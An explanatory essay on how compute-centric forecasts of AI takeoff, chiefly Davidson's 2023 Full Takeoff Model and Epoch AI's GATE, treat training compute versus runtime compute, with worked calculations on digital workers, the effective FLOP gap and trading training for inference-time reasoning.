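# Training compute and runtime compute in models of AI takeoff and automation

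## Training compute, runtime compute and why automation models need both

Models of AI takeoff and automation are quantitative forecasts of when AI systems will be able to do the work that people do now, and how quickly that change will come. A prominent group of these forecasts starts from computing power, or compute. AI developers use compute to train an AI system, and they and their customers then use more to run it. In these forecasts, training compute usually determines which tasks AI can do, and runtime compute (also called inference compute) determines how many AI workers there are. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, presents the best-known of them, the Full Takeoff Model. A later one is *GATE* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

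Both forecasts separate the roles of training compute and runtime compute, which was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. Since late 2024, developers have released AI models that tend to do better the longer they run on a problem, so runtime compute now affects what AI systems can do as well as how many can work at once.

### What happens in training and in running a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. A computer combines them with a numerical version of some text to predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The amount of computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP/s is the rate of computation, in operations per second.

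In training, the computer passes text through the model, compares the prediction with the token that really came next, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a database of AI models, gives the usual way of counting the operations. Passing one token forward through the model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the corrections (the backward pass) takes about 4 more. That gives

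$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens the model sees, counting repeats. Some models activate only a fraction of their weights for each token, and for those $N$ is the active number.

If a developer does not publish these figures, training compute can be estimated less precisely from the hardware used. For the large version of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, Epoch AI multiplied the reported 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s by each chip's peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, which gives about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

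Running a trained model requires only the forward pass. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes this in two stages. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in parallel and store intermediate results for each token. During decode, they produce the answer one token at a time, using the stored results for all earlier tokens. The weights account for about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Attention, the calculation that relates each token to the earlier text, adds an amount that grows with the length of that text.

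Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating one token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, ignoring attention, so a 1,000-token answer takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, one thirty-billionth of the training compute. But once the model has processed 30 trillion tokens for its users, three times the number it was trained on, its total runtime compute equals its training compute.

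Forecasters measure training in FLOP because a training run takes a finite amount of computation, but they use FLOP/s for an AI worker because it needs computation continuously. At 35 tokens a second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI assumed users would accept, the invented model needs 7 × 10¹² FLOP/s. An Nvidia H100 chip can do around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, according to *GATE*, so on arithmetic alone one chip could run about 140 such streams at once. Real chips run fewer because they also have to move data out of memory, which a FLOP count leaves out. Epoch AI's analysis of inference shows that in the decode stage this takes longer than the calculations.

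### A fixed cost and a recurring cost

A trained model's weights are a file that anyone who holds it can copy at almost no cost, and running one copy does not stop another from running. Economists call such goods non-rival, and *GATE* compares training to research and development for that reason, since the developer pays once and the result serves any number of copies. Runtime compute is a recurring cost because each task needs additional chip time, which no other task can use at that moment.

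Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* estimates that a typical frontier training run uses tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, while a single running instance uses a few dozen. An AI developer can spread the cost of one training run over as many instances as it has chips to run. Each additional surgeon, by contrast, needs a separate medical education, which limits how much it makes sense to spend on each one.

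This also means that doubling compute can more than double output. An owner can run twice as many copies of the current model and also train a better one that gets more output from each unit of runtime compute. Epoch AI's argument is conditional on prices holding steady as output grows, and it expects the effect to run out eventually for any particular good.

A model's weights are easy to copy, but the compute needed to run the copies is scarce. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's stock of Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips, which make up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce at the end of 2025. Running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, they could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second for prompts of 8,000 tokens. For prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are closer to what AI agents use on long jobs, the figure fell to 500 million. Capacity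 for a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, but it is limited at any given time, and copies working on one job are unavailable for another.

The boundary between training and runtime compute is blurry. Developers keep adjusting models after release, and they sometimes deploy an early version while training continues. Reinforcement learning also involves a lot of running the model during training, because the model produces many attempts and the developer rewards the good ones. *GATE* acknowledges this blurring but keeps the distinction on economic grounds. That seems reasonable in economic terms, since every copy of a model benefits from what training puts into the weights, while runtime compute is used up in producing a single answer.

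### Doing a task and replacing everyone who does it

Suppose that a country's electricity companies handle 20,000 customer calls at once during the busiest hour, each answered by a person. A developer then trains an AI model that handles calls as well as a good employee does, but the companies can rent only enough chips to run it on 2,000 calls at once. The model can do the job, but people still have to answer nine out of ten calls during that hour.

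In the opposite case, the companies have enough chips for a million simultaneous calls, but the model gets billing disputes wrong. Every copy has the same weights and the same weakness, so renting more chips to run more copies only produces more mishandled disputes.

Davidson distinguishes between performing a task and automating it. AI can *perform* a task if it is capable of doing it, but can *automate* the task only if there is also enough runtime compute to replace everyone who does it. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that could perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. An AGI that existed in only a handful of copies would meet that definition but leave most people's jobs unchanged.

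In the simplest kind of forecast, training compute determines which tasks AI can perform, and runtime compute determines how far it can automate them. The extent of automation depends on the runtime requirement, which is the compute per second needed to match one human worker on a task. A digital worker is the amount of AI labour that does as much of a task as one person. If handling a telephone call needs 10¹³ FLOP/s and the electricity companies have 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, they have 2,000 digital workers. *GATE* borrows two terms from economics, calling the range of tasks that AI can take on the *extensive margin* and the number of digital workers available for each task the *intensive margin*.

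A forecast of automation therefore needs both quantities. With training compute alone, a forecaster can estimate when AI will have a capability but has to assume there will be enough chips to use it. The stock of chips can be used to estimate how many AI workers could run, but not what they could do.

### Effective compute, orders of magnitude and takeoff

A raw count of operations misses the fact that algorithms improve. Studies that *GATE* cites found that the compute needed to train a neural network to a given benchmark accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months. Five years at that pace make each FLOP worth somewhere between 13 and 100 of the old ones. Forecasters therefore work with effective compute, which Davidson defines as physical compute multiplied by the quality of the software. For the largest training run, this becomes

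$$\text{effective compute} = \text{software} \times \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\$} \times \$\text{ spent}$$

so better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets all count in the same currency. The price of this convenience is that a single number has to stand for every kind of algorithmic progress. A new method might help large training runs more than small ones, or it might make training cheaper and leave the cost of running the model where it was. The second possibility matters a good deal when the subject is the balance between the two uses.

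These quantities vary so widely that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and two are a factor of one hundred. When factors multiply, their OOMs add, so ten times the spending combined with software ten times as efficient increases effective compute by two OOMs. Training the language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training its predecessor, GPT-2, a difference of about 2.5 OOMs.

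Davidson defines *takeoff* as the time between two milestones. At the first, AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks, and at the second it could readily automate every one. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. Cognitive tasks include the mental parts of manual jobs. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and workflows, and could make them within a year if they prioritised it. Takeoff therefore describes what AI could do, and actual adoption may come later. Davidson admits that starting at 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% was too low, because a single success such as automated driving might account for it, and 50% too high, because AI might have transformed the economy by then. The book *Superintelligence* instead uses "takeoff" for the period from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level.

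The period begins and ends with automation milestones, so its length depends on both training compute and runtime compute. The training part is called the *effective FLOP gap*, which is how much more effective training compute is needed for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than for AI that can perform 20% of them.

### Reasoning for longer at runtime

In the telephone example, more runtime compute meant more copies, but it can also make each copy better. Inference-time reasoning means improving a model's answers by letting it write more text, make more attempts or search further before it answers. A chess engine with more time on its clock examines more moves. A language model can write out intermediate steps before answering, each building on the ones before. It can also produce a hundred solutions to a problem and submit the best, which works especially well if a program can check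 the solutions automatically. The weights stay the same, and runtime compute rises with the amount of text. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer uses roughly forty times the runtime compute of one that answers immediately.

All of these techniques existed before late 2024, when developers began to train models specifically to use long reasoning, starting with OpenAI's o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1's performance improved consistently with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. Developers now offer models with adjustable reasoning effort, so the same weights can produce quite different scores. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 53.6 at its best and 1.7 points lower at medium effort. The gap can be far wider on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar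 interactive puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the standard test set-up, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. The scores did not rise steadily with compute, though. Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, better than at low effort, and the whole test cost less to run at maximum effort than at low. In a second set-up, which let the model reuse its earlier reasoning, it scored above 96% at every setting. Across the models on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the gains typically flatten out as thinking time grows.

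Both uses of runtime compute draw on the same chips, which complicates an automation forecast. If the electricity companies' model can settle billing disputes after all, but needs twenty times as much compute per call to do it, the chips that handled 2,000 ordinary calls can handle only 100 disputes. The companies have gained a task without any new training, but they have fewer digital workers. *GATE* allows for this by letting runtime compute affect both the range of tasks and the number of digital workers, while training compute mainly affects the range of tasks.

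One question is whether it still makes sense to use training compute as a measure of what AI can do and runtime compute as a measure of how many AI workers there are. A second is how far the predicted date of automation moves, and whether takeoff becomes faster or slower, if developers shift compute from one use to the other. The effect is hard to guess in advance, because relying on longer reasoning can make a capability available years earlier but leave too few digital workers to make much use of it.

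## How Davidson's 2023 model separates the two kinds of compute

The Full Takeoff Model simulates the world economy. Davidson designed it, and Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. Epoch AI also built a website where visitors can change the assumptions, and introduced it in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The size of the largest training run determines what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. Much of the world's remaining compute runs copies of the AI. Some of those copies work on improving chips and algorithms, so the next time step begins with more compute for both training and running AI.

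### One time step

At each step, the model first calculates the effective compute of the largest training run. Suppose, using invented numbers, that algorithms are 1,000 times as efficient as they were in 2020, a dollar buys 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the biggest developer spends $10 billion. The product is 10³² effective FLOP, so the run achieves what 10³² FLOP would have achieved with 2020 algorithms.

In Davidson's best-guess scenario, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 10³² effective FLOP and all of them at 10³⁶. The model's code calculates the other thresholds with a formula, which gives about 5 × 10³³ for half of all tasks and about 4 × 10³⁰ for the easiest 5%.

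The compute left after training determines how many copies of the AI can run. A person who works eight hours a day for 250 days works 7.2 million seconds a year, so an AI that needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to match that person uses about 7 × 10²² FLOP per work year. If the training run in the example took a tenth of the world's effective compute that year, 9 × 10³² FLOP remain, enough for about 12 billion work years. That exceeds the number of people alive, although AI can perform only a fifth of their cognitive tasks at this point.

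These digital workers produce goods and services and do hardware and software research. Their research, added to that of people, determines how much better chips and algorithms are at the next step. Davidson estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research is associated with about five doublings of FLOP per dollar, and each doubling of cumulative spending on software research with about 1.25 doublings of efficiency. More output also means more money for chips. Even without help from AI, he expects the largest training run to grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year once investors take AI seriously. In the example, next year's largest run would use about 5 × 10³² FLOP, and AI could perform more than 20% of tasks.

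### From copies to output

Epoch AI's *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a production function for each of the three activities. The inputs are capital, human labour, effective compute, the level of automation and total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much output the economy gets from a given set of inputs. Labour and TFP follow preset paths, and the simulation calculates the other inputs.

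All three are CES functions. The letters stand for constant elasticity of substitution, and they mean that a fixed number determines how easily one input can make up for a shortage of another. A simplified version for goods and services, in the usual notation for models of this kind, is

$$Y = \text{TFP} \times \left[\alpha K^{\sigma} + (1-\alpha)\,W^{\sigma}\right]^{1/\sigma}, \qquad W = \left(\int_0^1 T_i^{\,\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

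Here $K$ is capital, $\alpha$ is its weight, $W$ is all cognitive work combined, and $T_i$ is the amount of work that goes into task $i$. If AI cannot perform the task, $T_i$ is just the number of people doing it, $L_i$. If it can, then

$$T_i = L_i + \frac{C_i}{r_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the effective compute per second that runs AI on the task and $r_i$ is the runtime requirement. The fraction is the number of digital workers. Training compute decides which tasks get this extra term, and runtime compute decides how large it is.

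The exponents $\rho$ and $\sigma$ are negative, which means that plenty of work on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another. Davidson's best guess for $\rho$ is −0.5. To see what that implies, take capital out of the picture and suppose that AI automates a share $x$ of the tasks. The people who used to do them move to the remaining tasks, so each remaining task gets $1/(1-x)$ times as many people as before. If AI only keeps pace with people on its own tasks, output rises by that same factor. If there are unlimited copies, the automated tasks stop holding anything back, and

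$$W = \left[(1-x)\left(\frac{L}{1-x}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} = \frac{L}{(1-x)^{\,1-1/\rho}} = \frac{L}{(1-x)^3}$$

Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8. Automating 20% multiplies it by 1.25 to about 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by 4 to 64.

In Davidson's model, when AI can do a fifth of the tasks, going from just enough copies to an infinite number raises output by less than 60%, but when it can do three quarters of them, the same change raises output sixteenfold. Running extra copies adds little in the model until training has made AI able to do most of the tasks, so a developer with spare chips early in takeoff would usually do better to use them for a larger training run.

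The number of copies needed also changes during takeoff. *Takeoff speeds report*, the first part of Davidson's full report, gives the example of people whose jobs involved writing emails. If they have moved into programming, replacing all the programmers takes more copies of the AI.

Capital also limits what copies can do, because neither people nor AIs can perform the tasks that require machines and equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would raise world output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, compute for experiments takes the place of capital. It is still unclear how much this compute limits progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) fitted two versions of this kind of production function to data from four AI companies, and found that compute and researchers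 were substitutes in one and complements in the other.

### How the model divides up the chips

Davidson sets the shares of compute by rule. The rules change when AI can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, a moment he calls "wake-up", when investors and governments notice what AI is worth. (A footnote in the copy of the summary on Open Philanthropy's old website gives 3%.)

After wake-up, the share of the world's compute that goes to the largest training run roughly triples every year until it reaches a cap. A few years later, the run uses about 10% of the total. Worldwide spending on chips doubles about every three years, and spending on a single run cannot exceed about 1% of world output. The share of compute that runs AIs doing software research rises quickly to a cap of about 20%. The share for hardware research also rises, and the production of goods and services gets the rest.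 Human labour in hardware research grows by about 17% a year after wake-up, up from 4%, and in software research it grows by 25%, up from about 20%.

Under these rules, a simulation can greatly increase training compute without noticeably reducing the compute left for running AIs. If the largest training run goes from 1% of the world's compute to 10%, it grows by one order of magnitude, while the compute left for everything else falls from 99% to 90%, or 0.04 orders of magnitude. This stops being true once training takes most of the compute, but Davidson's caps keep training's share well below that level.

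The model leaves out the incentives of the companies that buy the chips, and Davidson calls his assumptions about how their investment changes "hacky". The simulated allocation of chips does not depend on whether a chip would be worth more serving customers or improving the next model. For instance, the 20% cap on software work stays in place however profitable faster software progress becomes.

### Inputs and headline results

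The two most important inputs on the compute side are the compute needed to train AGI (10³⁶ FLOP) and to run it (10¹⁶ FLOP/s), both with 2020 algorithms. For the training figure, Davidson took the median from the *Bio Anchors* report, Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast for Open Philanthropy, and multiplied it by ten because AGI is a higher bar than the "transformative AI" she was forecasting. The runtime figure is ten times a common median estimate of the human brain's compute, which the full report gives as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

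Davidson settled on an effective FLOP gap of 4 OOMs by making a judgement from evidence that supports different values. He guessed that going from 20% of tasks to all of them would take about two improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which suggests 5 OOMs. The relationship between brain size and intelligence in people and other animals suggests about 2. He considered anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer of a draft objected that several of these estimates are lower bounds, so it makes more sense to take the largest than to average them. Taking the largest would widen the gap and slow takeoff.

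Oddly, the code's formula for the other thresholds also lowers the requirement for the easiest tasks when the requirement for the hardest tasks rises. If a user raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP and keeps 20% of tasks at 10³², the formula lowers the requirement for the easiest 5% by a factor of about 12. Wake-up then arrives roughly two and a half years earlier, even though the user only assumed that AGI is harder. One could defend this, since tasks with widely spread requirements above the 20% mark may have widely spread requirements below it too. But this is a strong assumption to leave implicit, because so much else in the model depends on the date of wake-up.

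Davidson arrived at his results in stages, which makes it easier to see what drives them:

| Method | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- |
| Simple calculation, no help from AI in research | about 8 years |
| Full model, no help from AI in research | about 12 years |
| Full model, best-guess inputs | about 5 years |
| Monte Carlo simulation, median | about 3 years |

In the simple calculation, a rising share of the world's chips quickly covers one of the four orders of magnitude (OOMs), and progress through the other three is about 0.4 OOMs a year. The full model is slower at first because it includes more bottlenecks. Automating research then makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast.

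A toy calculation in a footnote gives the same speed-up as the simulation. It assumes progress runs at speed $1/x$, where $x$ is the fraction of the distance remaining. The last 80% then takes $0.8^2/2 = 0.32$ units of time, compared with 0.8 at a constant speed of one, a speed-up of 2.5. The simulation's result therefore depends less on its details than one might expect.

Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation of the model 10,000 times, with inputs drawn at random from Davidson's ranges. The median year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks was 2043, with a 10% chance of it by late 2029. Takeoff lasted 2.9 years at the median, 0.8 years at the 10th percentile and 12.5 at the 90th. (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians, 2045 and 3.6 years.) Two differences from the best-guess run shortened the median takeoff by about a year each. First,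 the simulation excluded draws in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. This removed many draws that combined easy AGI with a wide gap, which lowered the median gap to 3.3 OOMs and cut takeoff from about five years to about four. Second, the simulation allowed for the possibility that hardware and software research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy, which cut takeoff to about three years.

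The training requirement affects the model's results more than any other input. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10³⁶ to about 10³¹ FLOP, full automation came earlier, in 2033, and takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. Those figures depend on having enough chips to run AGI once it exists, which is more likely if training requires 10³⁶ FLOP than if it requires 10³¹.

### Why there are so many copies

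According to Davidson, runtime compute "is rarely a bottleneck to automation". The length of takeoff usually changes by less than a year if one considers only when AI could perform the tasks and drops the requirement to run enough copies of it.

This is because the training run is so large. At about 7 × 10²² FLOP per work year, the compute that trains a 10³⁶ FLOP model could instead supply about 14 trillion work years. Some discussions of the model use a runtime requirement of 1.67 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which lowers the figure to about 8 trillion. Davidson himself estimates that the world could run about 10 trillion AGIs by the time it trains the first one.

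Davidson is counting copies that run at the same time, which is a slightly different quantity, but the numbers are consistent. If training takes about four months, or 10⁷ seconds, the training chips must perform 10²⁹ effective FLOP/s. Once training ends, they can run 10 trillion (10¹³) copies at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each. The world's other chips could run more.

Davidson gives lower figures in one part of the full report. He writes there that when AGI arrives the world is typically "not too far off" being able to run 1 billion copies, and that 10 billion usually follow within two years. Both figures are at least 1,000 times lower than 10 trillion. They may reflect simulations with smaller training requirements, though Davidson also argues there that the requirement is high. Even a billion AGIs would far outnumber the tens of thousands of people he thought were working on software for advanced AI,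 so the conclusion still holds for research. But a billion would be too few to replace everyone in the economy.

Davidson separately assumes that once AI can perform a task, it will do so more cheaply than a person. He argues that an Nvidia A100 chip rented for about $1 an hour and delivered about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the equivalent of a human brain would cost about $10 an hour. At the model's own figure of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, it would cost $100 an hour, which is more than most workers earn. The assumption therefore holds only if better chips and algorithms lower the price before AGI arrives, as they do in the best-guess scenario. Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that the first AI to perform a valuable task could be very expensive to run, and that heavy demand could push chip prices back up.

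### When AGI is cheap to train

The abundance of copies depends on AGI taking a very large amount of compute to train. Training compute depends on both the size of the model and the amount of data, while runtime compute depends only on size. If developers increase the model and its training data in proportion, a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much compute to train but only ten times as much to run. The number of work years that the compute from one training run could support therefore grows with the square root of the training requirement.

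A shorter horizon length also reduces the compute needed to train a model, but not the compute needed to run it. *Bio Anchors* defines horizon length as how long a model has to work before it is clear whether it did well. A model that learns from ten-second tasks needs about five OOMs less training compute than one of the same size that learns from month-long tasks.

The table starts from Davidson's best guess and shows how many work years the compute for one training run could buy in each case.

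| FLOP to train AGI | Work years, if AGI is a smaller model | Work years, if AGI is the same size but needs less training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10³⁶ | 14 trillion | 14 trillion |
| 10³² | 140 billion | 1.4 billion |
| 10²⁸ | 1.4 billion | 140,000 |

Davidson warns that if AGI takes less than 10²⁸ FLOP to train, there may be too few copies to speed up research much. The right-hand column supports this. Suppose the world has ten times as much compute in a year as the largest training run uses, and 20% of it goes to AIs doing software research. At 10²⁸ FLOP, that gives about 280,000 digital workers, which is several times the number of people in the field but far fewer than in the best-guess scenario. At 10²⁷, it gives 28,000, which might only double the workforce. If AGI takes little compute to train because the model is small, the warning hardly applies, since even at 10²⁸ there would be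 billions of digital workers.

Replacing everyone in the economy takes far more copies than speeding up research does. With the same tenfold ratio and a runtime requirement fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a training requirement of 10³¹ FLOP means the world could run about 1.4 billion digital workers, fewer than the number of people with jobs. So at the median Davidson chose for his aggressive scenario, runtime compute could delay full automation even though there would be plenty for research. The delay might be short, because in the simulation AI is improving chips and algorithms very quickly by then.

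### Objections to the split

Effective compute applies the same software multiplier to training and running. The reviewer of Davidson's draft argued that a fixed multiplier is wrong even for training, because a better design can be worth more in larger runs. The evidence was a comparison of transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older type of network. As training compute rose, transformers' errors fell faster than those of LSTMs. Increasing training compute from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would make transformers' advantage about 150 times as large as it looked at the start, and three such breakthroughs would add a factor of several million.

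The published model kept the simple product. If the reviewer is right, AGI comes sooner than Davidson predicted but with fewer copies, because an algorithm that learns more from each FLOP of training doesn't necessarily take less compute to run. Each OOM of software progress that helps only training reduces the number of AGIs the training chips could run afterwards by an OOM. Three such OOMs would reduce Davidson's 10 trillion AGIs to 10 billion, so his conclusion about runtime compute has a wide margin at 10³⁶ FLOP, but a much smaller one at 10³¹ FLOP.

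*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also discusses chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The reviewer considered this a qualitative advance that measures of algorithmic efficiency do not capture, and "wouldn't be shocked" if a similar trick led to AGI within a few years. Davidson's framework represents all algorithmic progress as more effective compute, so it cannot directly show such a jump. He instead adjusted the results by hand. He gave a large discontinuity in AI progress around the human level a probability of about 6%, and mainly for that reason added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year. This adjustment covers the speed of takeoff but not the extra runtime compute that long reasoning uses, which would raise the runtime requirement just as AI became more capable.

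The reviewer also objected that AI in the simulation starts work as soon as it is capable and there are chips to run it. Real organisations take time to change how they work, and meanwhile the chips set aside for digital workers contribute less than the model predicts. Davidson replied that he does not expect long deployment delays in AI research or chip production, the two places where they would slow the feedback loop most, because neither deals directly with the public. He still lengthened his takeoff estimates by about 30% to allow for delays and other frictions.

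The reviewer also thought the draft made a serious omission by switching off the option to let the AI think for longer to make up for a smaller training run. With trillions of potential copies and only a few billion people to replace, there would be plenty of spare compute for longer thinking. When Davidson included the option, his best-guess date moved about five years earlier.

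## Trading training for thinking time inside Davidson's model

*Takeoff speeds report* describes a version of Davidson's model in which spare runtime compute makes up for a training run that is too small. Davidson thus allowed for inference-time reasoning in 2023, more than a year before OpenAI released o1. The draft that went to the outside reviewer had a section on the subject, and Davidson's list of open questions also mentions chain-of-thought prompting as a way to improve AI systems without retraining them. The usual description of his model leaves this out and treats training compute as the only thing that determines what AI can do.

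### How extra thinking replaces training

In the basic version of the model, each task has a fixed training threshold. If a task needs 10³⁶ effective FLOP, a run of 9 × 10³⁵ is no use for it, however many chips are free to run the resulting AI. With the tradeoff switched on, the smaller run can be enough, but each digital worker then takes more compute to run. Write $F_i$ for the training compute that task $i$ needs and $F$ for the largest training run so far. As before, $C_i$ is the compute that runs AI on the task and $r_i$ is the normal runtime requirement. When $F$ is smaller than $F_i$, a simple version of the rule is

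$$\text{digital workers on task } i = \frac{C_i}{r_i \times (F_i/F)^{m}}$$

The factor $(F_i/F)^m$, the inference multiplier, is how many times the normal runtime compute each worker now needs. The exponent $m$ is the tradeoff slope. If $m$ is 1, a model trained with a tenth of the required compute needs 10 times the normal runtime compute. If $m$ is 2, it needs 100 times, and if $m$ is 0.5, about 3 times. The rule also needs a cap on $F_i/F$, because otherwise an almost untrained model could do any task given enough chips.

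The multiplier applies to compute, and the amount of text can grow by more. If developers scale a model and its training data together, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute has about a tenth of the parameters, so it needs about a tenth as much compute to generate each token. At a multiplier of 100, the smaller model can therefore write roughly 1,000 times as much per task as the fully trained one (ignoring the compute used by attention).

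The tradeoff also blurs the distinction between performing a task and automating it, because whether AI can perform a task depends on how much runtime compute someone is willing to use. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson suggests that if AI is very expensive to run at first, the date when automation becomes profitable is more meaningful than the date when AI can first do the work.

### What a hundredfold smaller training run could do

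Suppose that AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP to train, as in Davidson's best guess, but the largest run so far used only 10³⁴. If that run took about four months, its chips can supply 10²⁷ effective FLOP/s. Each AI trained with 10³⁶ FLOP would need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run, so the chips could run 100 billion of them if such an AI existed. If $m$ is 1, two extra OOMs of runtime compute make up for the two missing OOMs of training. The weaker model can then do the work of one such AI with the compute meant for 100, so the developer gets 1 billion digital workers instead of 100 billion.

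The same calculation for other training runs and slopes gives the following numbers of digital workers, counting only the chips that did the training:

| Largest training run | AIs of the 10³⁶ kind the chips could run | Digital workers if m = 0.5 | Digital workers if m = 1 | Digital workers if m = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
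| 10³⁵ FLOP | 1 trillion | 300 billion | 100 billion | 10 billion |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 100 billion | 10 billion | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 10³³ FLOP | 10 billion | 300 million | 10 million | 10,000 |

The number of AI workers falls quickly as the training run shrinks, for two reasons. A smaller run needs fewer chips, so fewer are available to run AIs afterwards, and each worker needs more chips. Each OOM cut from the training run therefore reduces the number of workers by $1+m$ OOMs.

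Replacing everyone with a job takes about 3 billion digital workers, and 10 trillion is about 3.5 OOMs more than that. Dividing 3.5 by $1+m$ gives the reduction in training compute that the surplus can make up for, which is 2.3 OOMs if $m$ is 0.5, 1.8 if $m$ is 1, and 1.2 if $m$ is 2. A fairly poor exchange rate is therefore enough to make the training run needed for full automation more than ten times smaller. Even with an excellent rate, though, the run is still far larger than 10³² FLOP, the size at which AI can perform a fifth of tasks in Davidson's best-guess scenario.

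All this thinking could be fairly cheap. A digital worker with a multiplier of 100 uses 3.6 × 10²¹ effective FLOP an hour. If the 10³⁴ run cost $1 trillion, about the most that Davidson's spending cap allows, compute at the same price would cost 36 cents an hour per worker. A rush to buy chips would raise this cost, but it would have to rise a lot to reach a typical wage.

### How far the exchange can go

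David Schneider-Joseph was the reviewer who objected to the draft. He agreed to be named. The review itself does not give his name, but *Takeoff speeds report* credits him with suggestions for validating the model and links to the review. He listed the missing tradeoff as one of three problems of "high" severity. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, he argues for switching the tradeoff on because the model's results were very sensitive to it and because he thought there was a very strong case that AI developers would make this trade in practice.

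Schneider-Joseph also disagreed with Davidson about the evidence. Davidson had written in the draft that experiments typically supported trading at least a few OOMs, but no more "without additional tricks", while a theoretical argument seemed to support trading almost without limit. Schneider-Joseph saw no conflict between theory and experiment. He had sent Davidson a mathematical analysis of one version of the tradeoff in which there is also a theoretical limit, at about 3 OOMs.

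In theory, how much extra thinking time can make up for less training depends on the task. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of a million and a program can check the answers, a million attempts will find a correct one about 63% of the time. A weak model with enough chips can therefore solve such problems far beyond its normal level. But if a problem has 50 steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and nobody can check anything until the end, the chance of a fully correct attempt is about one in 10¹⁵. If a program can check each step, the same model needs about 100 single-step attempts on average to solve the whole problem. Using a single slope and a single cap for the whole economy averages over tasks as different as these.

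In 2023 there was little evidence for choosing the two numbers. A month after Davidson's summary, *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) compared several techniques for making this trade in real systems. Developers have since learned much more from models trained to reason.

The published results seem to include the tradeoff. Davidson's median date for AGI is 2043, compared with 2053 in *Bio Anchors*, although both use the same distribution of training requirements. He gives three reasons for the difference: higher maximum spending on the largest run, help from AI in research, and the possibility of using "enormous amounts of runtime compute" to reach full automation sooner. The third reason would make no sense if the tradeoff were switched off in the Monte Carlo simulation. Switching it on moved his best-guess date by about five years, so if it has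 a similar effect in the Monte Carlo, it accounts for around half of the ten-year difference.

Subtracting another five years from the 2043 median because AI can now think for longer would probably count the same effect twice. A better update would change the tradeoff's slope and cap to match the evidence from reasoning models since the forecast.

### Why the date moves more than the length of takeoff

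The tradeoff lowers the training requirement for the first tasks as well as the last. The size of the reduction depends on how much surplus runtime compute there is at each point. Davidson assumes that AI doing the easiest 20% of tasks needs about a hundredth of the FLOP/s to run that AGI needs. The largest training run also takes a smaller share of the world's chips at the start of takeoff, which leaves more for running AIs.

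Together, these estimates imply that the share of the world's chips that will later train AGI could run about 1 trillion AIs at the start of takeoff. Replacing people in a fifth of all work takes about 600 million AIs, so the surplus is about 3.2 OOMs, compared with 3.5 at the end of takeoff. If $m$ is 1, the training compute required falls by 1.6 OOMs at the start and 1.8 OOMs at the end, so the effective FLOP gap only shrinks from 4 OOMs to 3.8.

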